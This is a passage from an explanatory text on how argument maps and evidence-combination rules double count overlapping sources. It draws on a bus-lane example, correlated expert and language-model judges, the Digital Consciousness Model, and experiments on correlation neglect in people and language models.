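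If people combine arguments differently from the formulas, the formulas should be poor at predicting when people change their minds. Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026) tested this in *Have You Been Convinced?*, using discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. They took 500 discussions, half of which had ended in a delta, and had a language model divide each into statements and label which statements supported or attacked others. They then used a rule similar to the MLP-based one to compute how well the original opinion survived. They tried four ways to set the starting strengths: giving every statement the same value, scoring each statement's relevance to the opinion, scoring its position in the network, and combining the two scores.

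The best configuration had an AUC of 0.56, meaning that it had a 56% chance of ranking a random discussion with a delta above a random one without. Guessing gives 50%. Two language models that judged the discussions directly did no better than guessing. The method did worst when most statements supported the original opinion and when chains of argument were long, because the attacks then had little effect on the central claim. The language model's maps or the rule itself may partly explain the poor results. The published formula fails a basic requirement, that an argument with no links keep its starting score. With the formula's two main parameters set to 1, an unlinked statement that starts at 1 ends at 0.73.

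## Arguments that share a source: the arithmetic of double counting

Suppose a resident adds "the trial lane cut journey times" to the bus-lane map, without noticing that pro A already covers the same pilot. Other residents rate the new argument 0.6, the same as pro A. DF-QuAD then raises the root from 0.56 to 0.644, although nobody has learned anything new about the lane. Most combination rules do not prevent this double counting.

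### How arguments overlap

Two boxes on a map can share information in several ways:

- A verbatim copy repeats an argument word for word and deserves no extra weight.
- A paraphrase repeats it in other words. It usually deserves no extra weight either, but it may include a detail that the original lacked.
- Separate reports can come from one source, such as two newspaper articles about the city's pilot. The second article makes it less likely that the first got the results wrong, but it can't make the pilot itself more convincing.
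- Different arguments can rest on a common premise. "The pilot's sensors recorded shorter journeys" and "the pilot's sensors recorded punctual buses, so people will leave their cars at home" make different points, but both fail if the sensors were faulty.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a man who buys two different newspapers that both relied on one wire-service report. He gets more evidence than he would from two copies of one paper, but less than from two papers that did their own reporting.

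A common premise is the hardest kind of overlap to spot, and it also affects how far an objection should lower the root's score. Suppose the mapmaker adds the argument about punctual buses, rated 0.5, which brings the root to 0.63. Then an engineer proves that the sensors were faulty. If the mapmaker attaches this objection only to pro A, the root falls to 0.525. If the mapmaker attaches it to both arguments that rely on the sensors, the root falls to 0.35. Drawing the sensor data as a supporter of both arguments wouldn't help, because under DF-QuAD an argument that loses its supporter only returns to its base score.

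### Copying the pilot

The table shows the root's score when the map contains pro A once, twice and three times, with everything else unchanged.

| Rule | Once | Twice | Three times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.56 | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.70 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.541 | 0.724 | 0.846 | 1 |
| Multiplying all the likelihood ratios | 0.60 | 0.818 | 0.931 | 1 |
| Strongest argument only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
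| Correct probability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last row uses the earlier likelihood ratios of 3 for the pilot, 1.5 for the planners' forecast and 1/3 for the neighbouring town. Once the pilot is on the map, a copy of it is equally likely to appear whether or not the lane will work. The copy therefore has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 0.60.

DF-QuAD does better than the two rules that add or multiply without limit, but partly because this map happens to include con C. Each copy shrinks the supporters' product towards 0, while con C keeps the attackers' product at 0.40. The difference between the two products therefore can't exceed 0.40, and the root can't exceed 0.70. Without con C, the root would start at 0.86 and rise towards 1 as copies were added.

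Alfano and colleagues proposed replacing quadratic energy with a method that divides by the total strength of the arguments, so the score rises more slowly as copies are added. One version gives 0.502, 0.565 and 0.705 for one, two and three copies, but its score also approaches 1 with enough copies.

If the second argument instead describes a new, independent pilot, also rated 0.6 and with a likelihood ratio of 3, the correct probability is 0.818. DF-QuAD returns 0.644 whether the pilot is new or repeated, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. The strongest-argument rule is unaffected by copies only because it also ignores new, independent support.

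### Rehearsing old arguments

People can count evidence twice even when no box in an argument map is duplicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *One Argument Against An Army*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Freedonia suspects its neighbour Sylvania of causing meteor strikes, based on three pieces of evidence: the strikes hit cities near the border, Sylvania's stock market behaved oddly beforehand, and its ambassador muttered about "heavenly vengeance". Someone objects that Sylvania earns billions from trade with Freedonia. A believer recites the three arguments, sees that they outnumber the objection, and becomes more confident. When someone then objects that Sylvania has no space programme, the believer weighs the same three arguments against that objection alone and again counts three to one.

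Suppose, using invented numbers, that each argument for Sylvania's guilt has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each objection has a ratio of 1/2. Starting from even odds, three arguments make guilt 8 times as likely as innocence. The first objection should cut the odds to 4 to 1, the second to 2 to 1, and the third to even. A believer who counts the same three arguments again after each objection instead raises the odds from 8 to 1 to 32 to 1, then to 128 to 1 and 512 to 1. Yudkowsky argues that an objection should lower confidence even when the balance still favours the original belief.

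People can repeat an argument on a map by attaching it in a second place. Suppose someone answers con C with "but our pilot worked" and rates this attack 0.6. DF-QuAD cuts con C to 0.24 and raises the root from 0.56 to 0.74, which is more than any number of extra copies beside pro A could raise it. But the pilot's success is no reason to doubt what happened in the neighbouring town. To attack con C properly, someone would have to explain why that town's lane is a poor guide to this one.

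### How much several related sources are worth

Most overlap is partial, so neither full weight nor zero weight is correct for the second argument. The size of the discount is easiest to derive for numerical estimates. Suppose *k* consultants each estimate how many minutes the lane will save. Each estimate equals the true figure plus a normally distributed error with variance σ², and the errors of any two consultants have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *k*²:

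variance of average = [*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ²] / *k*² = σ² × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*

The average of *n* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent consultants that the group is worth:

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

The group is equivalent to *k* independent consultants when ρ = 0 and to one when ρ = 1. Three consultants with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 3/2.2 ≈ 1.36. Adding more hardly helps, because the formula cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 1.67 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the normally distributed case and concluded that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

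The same discount applies to likelihood ratios if the errors are normally distributed and the consultants give the same estimate. If each estimate alone has a ratio of 3, the three together have a ratio of 3^1.36 ≈ 4.5. If these consultants replace the pilot on the bus-lane map, the probability is 0.69. Counting only one of them would give 0.60, and counting all three as independent would give 0.93.

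Correlations like this arise when people work from the same data. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) examines how to combine expert opinions that are dependent for this reason. Suppose three consultants each average ten days of traffic measurements, and six of those days are the same for all three. If the days are independent, the correlation between the consultants' errors is 6/10 = 0.6. Together the consultants have data from 18 different days, but the average of their reports is only as precise as an average of 13.6 independent days, because it counts the six shared days three times. A council that obtained the raw measurements could use all 18 days equally, which is a good reason to record where each estimate's data came from.

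The formula assumes that every pair of sources overlaps equally. If three of four reports are copies of one another and the fourth is independent, the average correlation between pairs is 0.5, and the formula counts the four as 1.6 independent reports. That is correct for a plain average, which gives the copied report three-quarters of the weight. But merging the copies first leaves two independent reports.

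Language models' judgments overlap a good deal too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often models made the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had an error correlation of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies did little to reduce the overlap. On the first dataset, their errors were about as correlated as those among Gemini models. Five smaller open-weight models, each given two prompts to make ten judges, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

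*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another and found their votes together equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Established methods of reweighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the correct answers.

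Neither paper tested argument maps, but methods such as MArgE collect arguments from several models, and it would be a mistake to treat the models' agreement as independent confirmation. Adding weaker but less similar models doesn't always solve the problem. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% on the same examples for the three leading models from different companies.

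Estimating ρ requires a set of cases with known answers. Hossain and colleagues had more than a thousand, but a council considering one proposed bus lane has none, so it would have to guess ρ.

### Merging duplicates

The obvious way to handle exact copies is to delete all but one. Paraphrases need more judgment, because merging two arguments that only partly overlap can make an objection to one count against both. *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from an online debate about immortality. One participant argues that nobody has lived to 150, so we shouldn't expect to without dramatic medical advances. Another argues that everyone in history has died, so the possibility of immortality keeps shrinking. Someone replies that a possibility close to zero still isn't zero. The reply answers the argument about shrinking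 possibilities but has little bearing on the one about living to 150. If a moderator had merged the two, the reply would have weakened both.

The moderator also has to choose which rating to keep. Suppose the bus-lane map contains the pilot twice, once rated 0.6 and once 0.4. Keeping the higher rating gives the root a value of 0.56, averaging gives 0.525, and keeping the lower gives 0.49. Amgoud and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on what the ratings measure. If they measure the credibility of whoever made the argument, keeping the more credible version makes sense. If they are users' votes, an average may be fairer, since a provocative wording can attract more votes than a dull one.

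### Rules that take similarity into account

Amgoud and colleagues preferred to keep partly similar arguments separate and let the combination rule discount them. One of their three methods works like this:

1. Rank the attackers of a claim from strongest to weakest.
2. Count the strongest in full.
3. Multiply the strength of each of the others by its "novelty", the share of it that the stronger ones don't already cover.
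4. Add up the adjusted strengths, and divide the claim's starting score by 1 plus the total.

In the immortality debate, the claim under attack starts at 1 and its three attackers have strengths of 1, 0.75 and 0.33. Multiplying these strengths by assumed novelties of 1, 0.5 and 0.09 lowers the total attack from 2.08 to about 1.40 and raises the claim's score from 0.32 to 0.42. The other two methods, which average the strengths of similar arguments, give scores of 0.39 and 0.41.

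*A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity* (Amgoud and David, 2021) generalizes this approach. It adjusts the arguments' strengths for similarity, aggregates them, and then applies the result to the claim's starting score. Its rules cover only attacks, but the same adjustment would work on the arguments supporting the bus lane. A full copy of pro A would have an adjusted strength of 0 and leave the DF-QuAD score at 0.56. A paraphrase that is half new would have an adjusted strength of 0.3 and raise the score to 0.60.

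The adjustment can also go wrong. Under one of the averaging methods, two identical attackers of strength 1 have a joint force of 1, as they should, but adding an unrelated attacker of strength 0 raises the joint force to 1.5. Amgoud and David criticized this method for altering the strengths of arguments that have nothing in common. Their replacement uses only an argument's greatest similarity to any argument ranked before it, so it doesn't account for the combined effect of several smaller overlaps. They left removing the exact amount of redundancy to future work.

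Comparing arguments in pairs also loses information. Amgoud and colleagues describe two groups of three arguments, each argument with three premises. In both groups, every pair of arguments shares exactly one premise. In the first group, each pair shares a different premise, so there are six distinct premises in total. In the second group, all three arguments share the same premise, so there are seven. The second group contains more evidence, but no measure based on pairs can detect the difference.

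All these rules also need someone to supply the similarities. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) describes a measure that compares premises and conclusions separately and takes a weighted average. For double counting, only the premises should matter, because arguments that support the same root often have the same conclusion. With equal weights, arguments from two independent pilots with the same conclusion but no shared premises would still get a similarity of 0.5, and the second would lose half its strength. Measures based on wording have a related weakness, since they may give a high similarity to reports of two different pilots and a low one to differently worded arguments that depend on the same sensors.

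### Grouping arguments under a shared parent

A mapmaker can also put all the arguments about the pilot under one box, "the pilot succeeded", and connect only that box to the root. Under DF-QuAD, this may leave the root's score unchanged. If the new box starts at 0 and two copies of pro A support it, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the root ends at 0.644, the same as when both copies support the root directly. If the box starts at 0.6, the root ends at 0.678, the same as when three copies support it directly.

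The box helps more under quadratic energy. The box's score can't exceed 1, so the root can't rise above 0.66 however many copies the box contains, whereas copies attached directly to the root would push its score towards 1.

For grouping to work under DF-QuAD, the mapmaker has to limit how much the box can affect the root. Multiplying the box's score by a link weight of 0.6 would keep the root at or below 0.56. Someone has to choose that limit, and it should reflect how much we would learn about the permanent lane from a pilot we were sure had succeeded.

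### A network with the common cause as a node

A Bayesian network can calculate that limit. It is a diagram of variables with a probability for each one given its causes. For two newspaper articles about the pilot, arrows run from "the lane works" to "the pilot succeeded", and from there to each article. As before, the pilot succeeds 90% of the time if the lane works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose each newspaper reports success 90% of the time when the pilot succeeded and 20% of the time when it failed, and that the newspapers make mistakes independently.

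If the lane works, a given article reports success 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of the time. If it doesn't, the figure is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. One article therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.02. For two articles, the calculation is:

(0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 × 0.2²) / (0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.2²) = 0.733/0.271 ≈ 2.70

Multiplying the two ratios as if the articles were independent would give 4.10. With ten articles, the network gives a ratio of almost exactly 3, while multiplication gives more than 1,000. The correct ratio can't exceed 3, because even knowing for certain that the pilot succeeded would give a ratio of only 3.

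The network also handles objections correctly. If the city admits that the pilot failed, both articles lose their force, and nobody has to remember to attach the objection to each one.

Even this small network needs five probabilities, including the starting probability that the lane works, and it would need more if one newspaper were less reliable than the other. If one newspaper copied the other, the network also needs a link between the articles. People have to know where the reports came from before they can draw the network, and it will leave out any cause that nobody has noticed. The trial of BARD, a software tool for building such networks, tested whether groups can build them well enough to benefit.

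### The Digital Consciousness Model

The Digital Consciousness Model, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities released in January 2026, shows how far shared parents can limit double counting in a large evidence model. Shiller and colleagues built it to assess whether AI systems and animals are conscious, meaning they have subjective experience. *The Economist* used the model with updated data in August 2026.

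The bottom layer has 206 indicators, such as whether a system can recognise itself. Experts estimate the probability that a system has each one. The indicators are evidence for 70 subfeatures, which are evidence for 20 features, such as attention and self-modelling. The features are evidence for or against consciousness according to 13 "stances", which range from scientific theories to the informal view that a system is conscious if it seems like a person. Each stance has its own Bayesian model, and a weighted average combines their results. From a starting probability of 1/6, the median result was 0.08 for 2024 language models, about 0.5 for chickens and 0.85 for humans. The team warns against taking these figures literally, because they depend heavily on the starting probability.

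The model assumes that the nodes directly below any node are independent of each other, given whether that node's property is present. Shiller and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic because many indicators have a common cause, and say that it "presents a risk of double-counting". They kept it because modeling correlations would make the model harder to compute and specify, and would add parameters that might overfit. They think that grouping overlapping indicators under the same subfeature partly reduces the risk, because the indicators can then affect the result only through that subfeature.

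Their example is an assessment of language ability with 20 tests of syntax and only two of meaning. Suppose a system passes every test and every link in the model has "moderate" strength, for which the published likelihood ratio is about 2.4. If all the tests bear directly on language ability, the syntax tests multiply the odds that the system has it by about 40 million, and the meaning tests multiply them by less than 6. If syntax and meaning are separate subfeatures, the syntax tests together multiply the odds by at most 2.4, and the meaning tests by about 1.8.

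So the cap works very well against large numbers of similar tests, but it does less to correct for overlap within a small group. If the two meaning tests always give the same result, they should count as one test and multiply the odds by about 1.4, not 1.8.

A shared parent also doesn't help when the overlapping indicators are in different branches. The list includes both "Self-Representation" and "Self-Representations", and both concern whether a system represents itself differently from how it represents others. If they are under the same subfeature, its link limits their combined effect, but otherwise each passes evidence upwards without any adjustment for the other.

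The features have no common parent except consciousness itself, so nothing limits overlap between them. A language model might refer to itself, explain its beliefs and show a stable personality all because it was trained on human writing. If those indicators feed different features, the calculation counts the effect of that training several times. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that independence is implausible at this level too, because on some theories features are highly correlated or matter only in combination. The 13 stances reuse many of the same indicators, but this doesn't multiply the evidence, because the calculation averages their results.

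Double counting makes the results too extreme in either direction. Missing indicators can overlap as easily as present ones, so double counting could have made the 0.08 for language models too low. As a separate simplification, the model draws each indicator at random and independently from the experts' probabilities in each run. Related indicators therefore appear together less often than they should, which probably makes the results less extreme.

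The published sensitivity tests vary the starting probability and the link strengths, but not the independence assumption. The team may add correlations between features or indicators to future versions. Even then, nobody can check the results against known cases of consciousness in other systems, so the remaining error will be hard to measure.

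## Whether people and language models discount repeated evidence

A map needs less correction for overlapping sources if its raters already allow for the overlap. A resident who notices that three arguments all come from the city's pilot might give the second and third low ratings, and a language model might do the same. A combination rule that discounted those arguments again would then give them too little weight. In experiments, many people fail to adjust for overlap even when they have all the information they need. The best current language models can adjust almost perfectly when the prompt states how the reports depend on each other, but real maps rarely include that information.

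### Correlation neglect

Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, noisy estimate. A control group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and the reports of three "intermediaries", each of which had averaged A's estimate with one other computer's.

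In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that A's number is 12 can recover the others. For example, the first intermediary's 10.5 means that computer B produced 2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9. The best estimate for both groups is 7.75, the average of the four original numbers. Someone who averages the four reports at face value gives A's number 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%, and gets 9.88. The median answer was 7.95 in the control group and 9.2 in the second group.

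The second group's median answer fell between the correct answer and the face-value answer in all ten rounds, and its answers differed significantly from the control group's in nine. These people knew about the averaging, since they had a diagram of it and had to calculate some of the intermediaries' reports before they could start. Raising the maximum payment from 10 to 30 euros made no difference.

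Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's typical answer on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 means taking every report at face value. The online appendix to the published version of their *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* gives a median of 0.68 for people who saw the averaged reports and 0.05 for the control group. A statistical model that sorted the first group into two types put about 17% very near the correct answer and the other 83% at about 0.8.

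Experience and interaction didn't eliminate the error. People's answers did not improve over the ten rounds, though they received no feedback. In another version, 144 people saw the averaged reports and then traded assets whose value was the number they had estimated, with feedback after every round. Their median was 0.69, and market prices were too high when A's number was high and too low when it was low. The error also appeared when people forecast German economic growth from newspaper articles about two related forecasts.

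A simpler version of the task did remove it, bringing the median down to 0.00. Drawing people's attention to the independent numbers behind the reports also had a large effect. Most participants could evidently do the arithmetic but didn't realise they needed to. This is encouraging for argument maps, because a label such as "these three arguments all rely on the city's pilot" may be enough to prompt some raters to adjust.

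### Many articles, one source

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, studied a situation closer to ordinary reading. Participants saw several sources that agreed on a conclusion. In one condition each source drew on a different primary source, and in the other they all drew on the same one. Across four experiments, participants were about equally confident in the conclusion in both conditions, even when they had just said that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

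Some of that confidence may be reasonable. If four journalists could each have chosen any study and all chose the same one, their choices are some evidence that the study is good. But this can't justify counting one study as four, unless the journalists are extremely good judges of research.

Dependence between sources can also strengthen their evidence when their reports are contradictory or incomplete, as Pilditch and colleagues proved in *Dependencies in Evidential Reports* (2020). Suppose one consultant predicts that the bus lane will fail, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. A second consultant, who usually agrees with the first, reads this report before writing their own but predicts success. If the second consultant would contradict such a report 30% of the time when the lane will work and only 5% of the time when it won't, the disagreement has a ratio of 6, and the two reports together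 favour the lane by 2 to 1. If the consultants had worked separately, with ratios of 1/3 and 3, their reports would have cancelled out.

Pilditch and colleagues found that lay people accepted the assumptions behind this result but did not see what those assumptions implied for their own probability judgments. So a mapmaker shouldn't automatically reduce the weight of every argument that is linked to another.

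### Persuasion bias

Repeated evidence misleads people more when they talk to each other, because they can hear their own opinions back from others. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) modelled this as "persuasion bias", in which people treat everything their contacts tell them as new, independent information, even when it partly repeats what they have already heard. Their model builds on DeGroot's (1974), in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts.

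Suppose a campaigner thinks the bus lane will save 8 minutes and three neighbours each think it will save 2. All four have equally good, independent information, so the best estimate is the average, 3.5. The campaigner talks to all three neighbours, who talk only to the campaigner. In each round, everyone averages their own estimate with those of the people they talk to.

| | Campaigner | Each neighbour |
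|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 |
| After one round | 3.5 | 5 |
| After two rounds | 4.63 | 4.25 |
| Eventually | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The campaigner reaches the correct answer after one round, but then moves away from it because the neighbours' new estimates of 5 include the campaigner's own original 8. All four end up at 4.4, so a poll would find a consensus but not how it formed. The campaigner's first opinion has 40% of the weight in that figure and each neighbour's has 20%, only because the campaigner has more contacts.

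The evidence that real networks behave this way is weaker than the evidence for correlation neglect itself. Enke and Zimmermann describe the results of one direct laboratory test, by Corazzini and colleagues, as mixed. They also suggest that double counting could help explain why groups often reach more extreme views than their members started with, since members who received the same information may treat each other's opinions as extra support for it.

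This is a reason for debate sites to collect ratings before people see or discuss each other's. Ratings collected afterwards may count the opinions of the best-connected participants several times, and no formula applied to the averages can correct this.

### Language models with a known correct answer

Older language models handled evidence inconsistently even when none of it was repeated. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on science questions fell from 0.85 to 0.71 when an irrelevant passage was attached.

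*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports the most precise test of repeated evidence. It uses 2,976 constructed cases in which a short program can calculate the correct probability. Each case has a hidden state, either 0 or 1, with a stated prior probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Two sources each have their own reading of the state, which may be wrong. Each source issues three reports of its reading, and random errors can flip each report.

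Every report, taken alone, is correct 65% of the time. What varies is the correlation between a source's reports, meaning how far they tend to be right or wrong together:

- At a correlation of 0, the source's reading is always right and each report has a separate 35% chance of error. The three reports are therefore independent evidence.
- At 0.3, the reading is right about 75% of the time and each report has a 20% chance of misstating it.
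- At 0.6, the reading is right about 69% of the time and each report has a 10% chance of misstating it.
- At 1, the reading is right 65% of the time and the reports never misstate it. The second and third reports add nothing to the first.

When all three reports from a source agree, they are worth 3, 1.70, 1.27 or 1 independent reports at these four levels of correlation. The effective-number formula for consultants' estimates gives slightly higher values at the two middle levels, 1.88 and 1.36, because it assumes normally distributed errors. When a source's reports split two to one, the source is worth exactly one report at any correlation below 1, because the dissenting report cancels one of the other two.

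The prompt gave the models the prior, the error rates and the correlation, and labelled each report with its source. It left out only the correct answer. In the example prompt that Shao and colleagues print, the prior is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.3. One source reports 1 three times, and the other reports 1 twice and 0 once. The first source's reports are equivalent to 1.70 independent reports in favour of 1, and the second's to one, for a total of 2.70. Each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35 ≈ 1.86, so the odds in favour of 1 are 1.86^2.70 ≈ 5.3 to 1, a probability of 0.84. Treating all six reports as independent gives 0.92.

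Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 2,974 of the 2,976 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 2,975. The two smaller models did much worse. The table shows how many independent reports they counted three agreeing reports as.

| Correlation | Correct | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.78 |
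| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.12 |

At a correlation of 1, Haiku counted a source nearly three times. Two open-weight models from other companies, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave it weights of 3.4 and 5.5. Luna mostly stayed near the prior and repeated it in more than half of its answers, so it avoided double counting by ignoring most of the evidence.

Different settings may explain part of the gap. Opus and Sol used a reasoning mode at low effort, while Haiku and Luna had theirs switched off. Haiku still wrote out some working before its answer. When a later version of the prompt prohibited this, the number of its answers within 0.001 of the correct one fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Anyone who uses a model to rate arguments should therefore let it work through the evidence before it gives a number.

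### The cost of counting each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to "use only its earliest original report and count it once". This instruction is right when the later reports are copies, but otherwise it discards information.

In the printed example, the earliest report from each source is 1, so the rule gives 0.78 instead of 0.84. If the second source's dissenting report had arrived first, the rule would have kept a 1 and a 0 and returned 0.5, although the six reports and their correct interpretation would be the same.

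The table gives the error of this rule and two others, calculated without any language model. The error is the average squared distance from the correct probability, which is also the amount the rule adds to the best possible Brier score.

| Correlation | Earliest report from each source | Majority view of each source | All reports as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 | 0.0092 |
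| 0.6 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 | 0.0209 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0296 |

At a correlation of 0, an error of 0.0447 means the rule's answers are typically about 0.21 away from the correct probability. This error raises the Brier score from 0.133, the best possible, to 0.178, the score someone would get with two independent reports instead of six.

Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, but it made them less accurate because they had already been weighting the reports correctly and the instructed rule was cruder. Their error rose from practically zero to 0.044 when the reports were independent. It rose less at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, and did not rise at a correlation of 1.

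The instruction raised Haiku's error from 0.014 to 0.043 when the reports were independent, but cut it from 0.031 to 0.001 when they were copies. Luna's error fell from 0.079 to 0.065 when the reports were independent, but not because Luna followed the rule. It matched the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the same as the prior. The instruction seems to have helped mainly by getting Luna to move away from the prior more often.

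Two gentler changes each reduced the average error across the four models by less than 0.002. One listed the reports under a heading for each source. The other added a note telling the model that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. Unlike the count-once rule, the note did almost no harm to any of the four models.

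If a mapmaker can't estimate the correlation, taking the majority view of each source (average error 0.006 over the four levels in the table) looks safer than treating all the reports as independent (0.015) or keeping the earliest (0.020). These figures are for two sources with three reports each, so the ranking could change in other cases. Taking a majority also requires several comparable reports from each source, and a map may have only one chart and one newspaper summary of it.

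### When nobody states the dependence

In a follow-up with 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues withheld the error rates and the correlation, and described the dependence in words, using four levels. Opus came within 0.001 of the original answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435. With the numbers, both had done so in all 998. The differing answers weren't necessarily mistakes, because a verbal description doesn't determine an exact answer. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86, not far above the correct 1.70. But the researchers still told the models which reports came from the same source.

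Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested the more realistic case where a model sees passages of text rather than statistics. They used real arguments and web pages about contested claims, and measured the probability that four small open-weight models assigned to one side's answer. In one comparison, the models saw the same 160 words from a single document, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words each. Splitting the text raised the probability of the side it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points.

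When the 160 words came from four separate sources, putting them into one record caused the opposite error, lowering the probability by 9 to 32 points. Part of these effects came from the extra headers and identifiers that four records need. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same length and number of slots, the effects mostly shrank to between 1 and 13 points but kept the same direction in all 16 comparisons. People show a similar splitting bias when they weight the parts of an attribute separately.

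The results were less regular when the repeated material wasn't copied word for word. Liu and colleagues rewrote a marketing brief for an invented product as four records in different genres. Presenting these separately raised the product's probability by 10 to 27 points in three models and lowered it by 4 points in the fourth. The order of the records also had a large effect. In one model, merging four independent records lowered the product's probability by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the reverse order, so no fixed discount could correct that model.

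These models were small, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how Opus or Sol would treat the same passages. Even a stronger model couldn't always tell which records share a source. Liu and colleagues prove that this can be determined from text alone only if the same text could never have come from two different sets of sources. Suppose two newspapers print similar stories about the pilot. Both reporters may have examined the city's data, or one may have rewritten the other's story. If the articles would read the same either way, no model can tell from the text alone which happened.

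Software can still find likely overlaps. In the marketing test, a method that compares meaning separated the single campaign from the independent sources, while methods that match wording grouped none of the rewritten records correctly. The records followed deliberately regular templates, which probably made the task easier than it would be with real articles.

A model may also identify an overlap without acting on it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models suggested answers to problems and separately asked them to check those answers. In logic problems, models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when checking it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. A model might therefore report that two arguments share a source and then rate both at full strength, though Kawada and Kellis didn't test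 that case.

They did find that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, so models discount later evidence to some extent. But the order of the evidence also changed the result, which it wouldn't under Bayes' rule. Models were more persuaded by suggestions they already considered likely, including those that matched mistakes they tended to make. This makes it riskier to have one model rate arguments written by another, because leading models often make the same errors.

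### What to record

Since neither raters nor software can reliably reconstruct where arguments came from, the person who adds an argument should record it at the time. For the bus lane, the record might look like this:

| Argument | Original source | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot found shorter journeys | City's sensor data from the pilot | The original measurements |
| The trial lane cut journey times | The same sensor data | Nothing: a rewording |
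| Newspaper report on the pilot | The same sensor data, plus interviews with drivers | The interviews |
| Planners expect fewer cars | Planners' traffic forecast | Unknown: may use pilot data |
| The neighbouring town's lane changed nothing | That town's own traffic counts | Separate measurements |

The original source should be the measurement, event or witness that produced the information, not the web page where someone found it. The last column matters because readers can't tell from a shared source label whether a report is new or a copy. It would also keep people from applying the count-once rule to three separate measurements just because the same city department took them.

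An objection to one source, such as that the sensors were faulty, has to apply to every argument that relies on that source, so a count of independent sources isn't enough. As Liu and colleagues point out, two articles can share a source for one claim and be independent on another. The newspaper report relies on the sensor data for journey times, but its interviews may be new evidence about whether drivers obey the lane markings. The map should therefore record sources separately for each link between an argument and the statement it bears on.

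The map should also record any common source behind the ratings, such as a campaigner whom five residents all heard before rating the pilot, or a single language model that supplied every rating.

Some entries will remain "unknown". The mapmaker can then calculate the score twice, once treating the doubtful arguments as independent and once counting only one of them. The two newspaper articles about the pilot each have a likelihood ratio of about 2.02. With even prior odds, the probability is 0.80 if both articles count fully and 0.67 if only one counts. The Bayesian network for these articles gives 0.73.

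The correct answer usually falls inside this range when sources agree and tend to make the same mistakes. It can fall outside when witnesses coordinate false stories, or when a source contradicts a report it would normally follow. If the two scores would lead to different decisions, the council should ask the planners what data they used before collecting more ratings.

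## Tests of structured methods with people

Recording sources makes a map easier to check, but a council also needs to know whether drawing and scoring the map makes its conclusion more likely to be right. A resident who has worked through the bus-lane map may explain their view much more clearly and still be too confident in it. To find out whether a method improves accuracy as well as clarity, researchers have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't, on questions with known answers. Most evidence of this kind comes from related methods that share some parts of the weighted argument map: the list of reasons, the diagram, the scoring rule or the group.

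### Writing down reasons against your own answer

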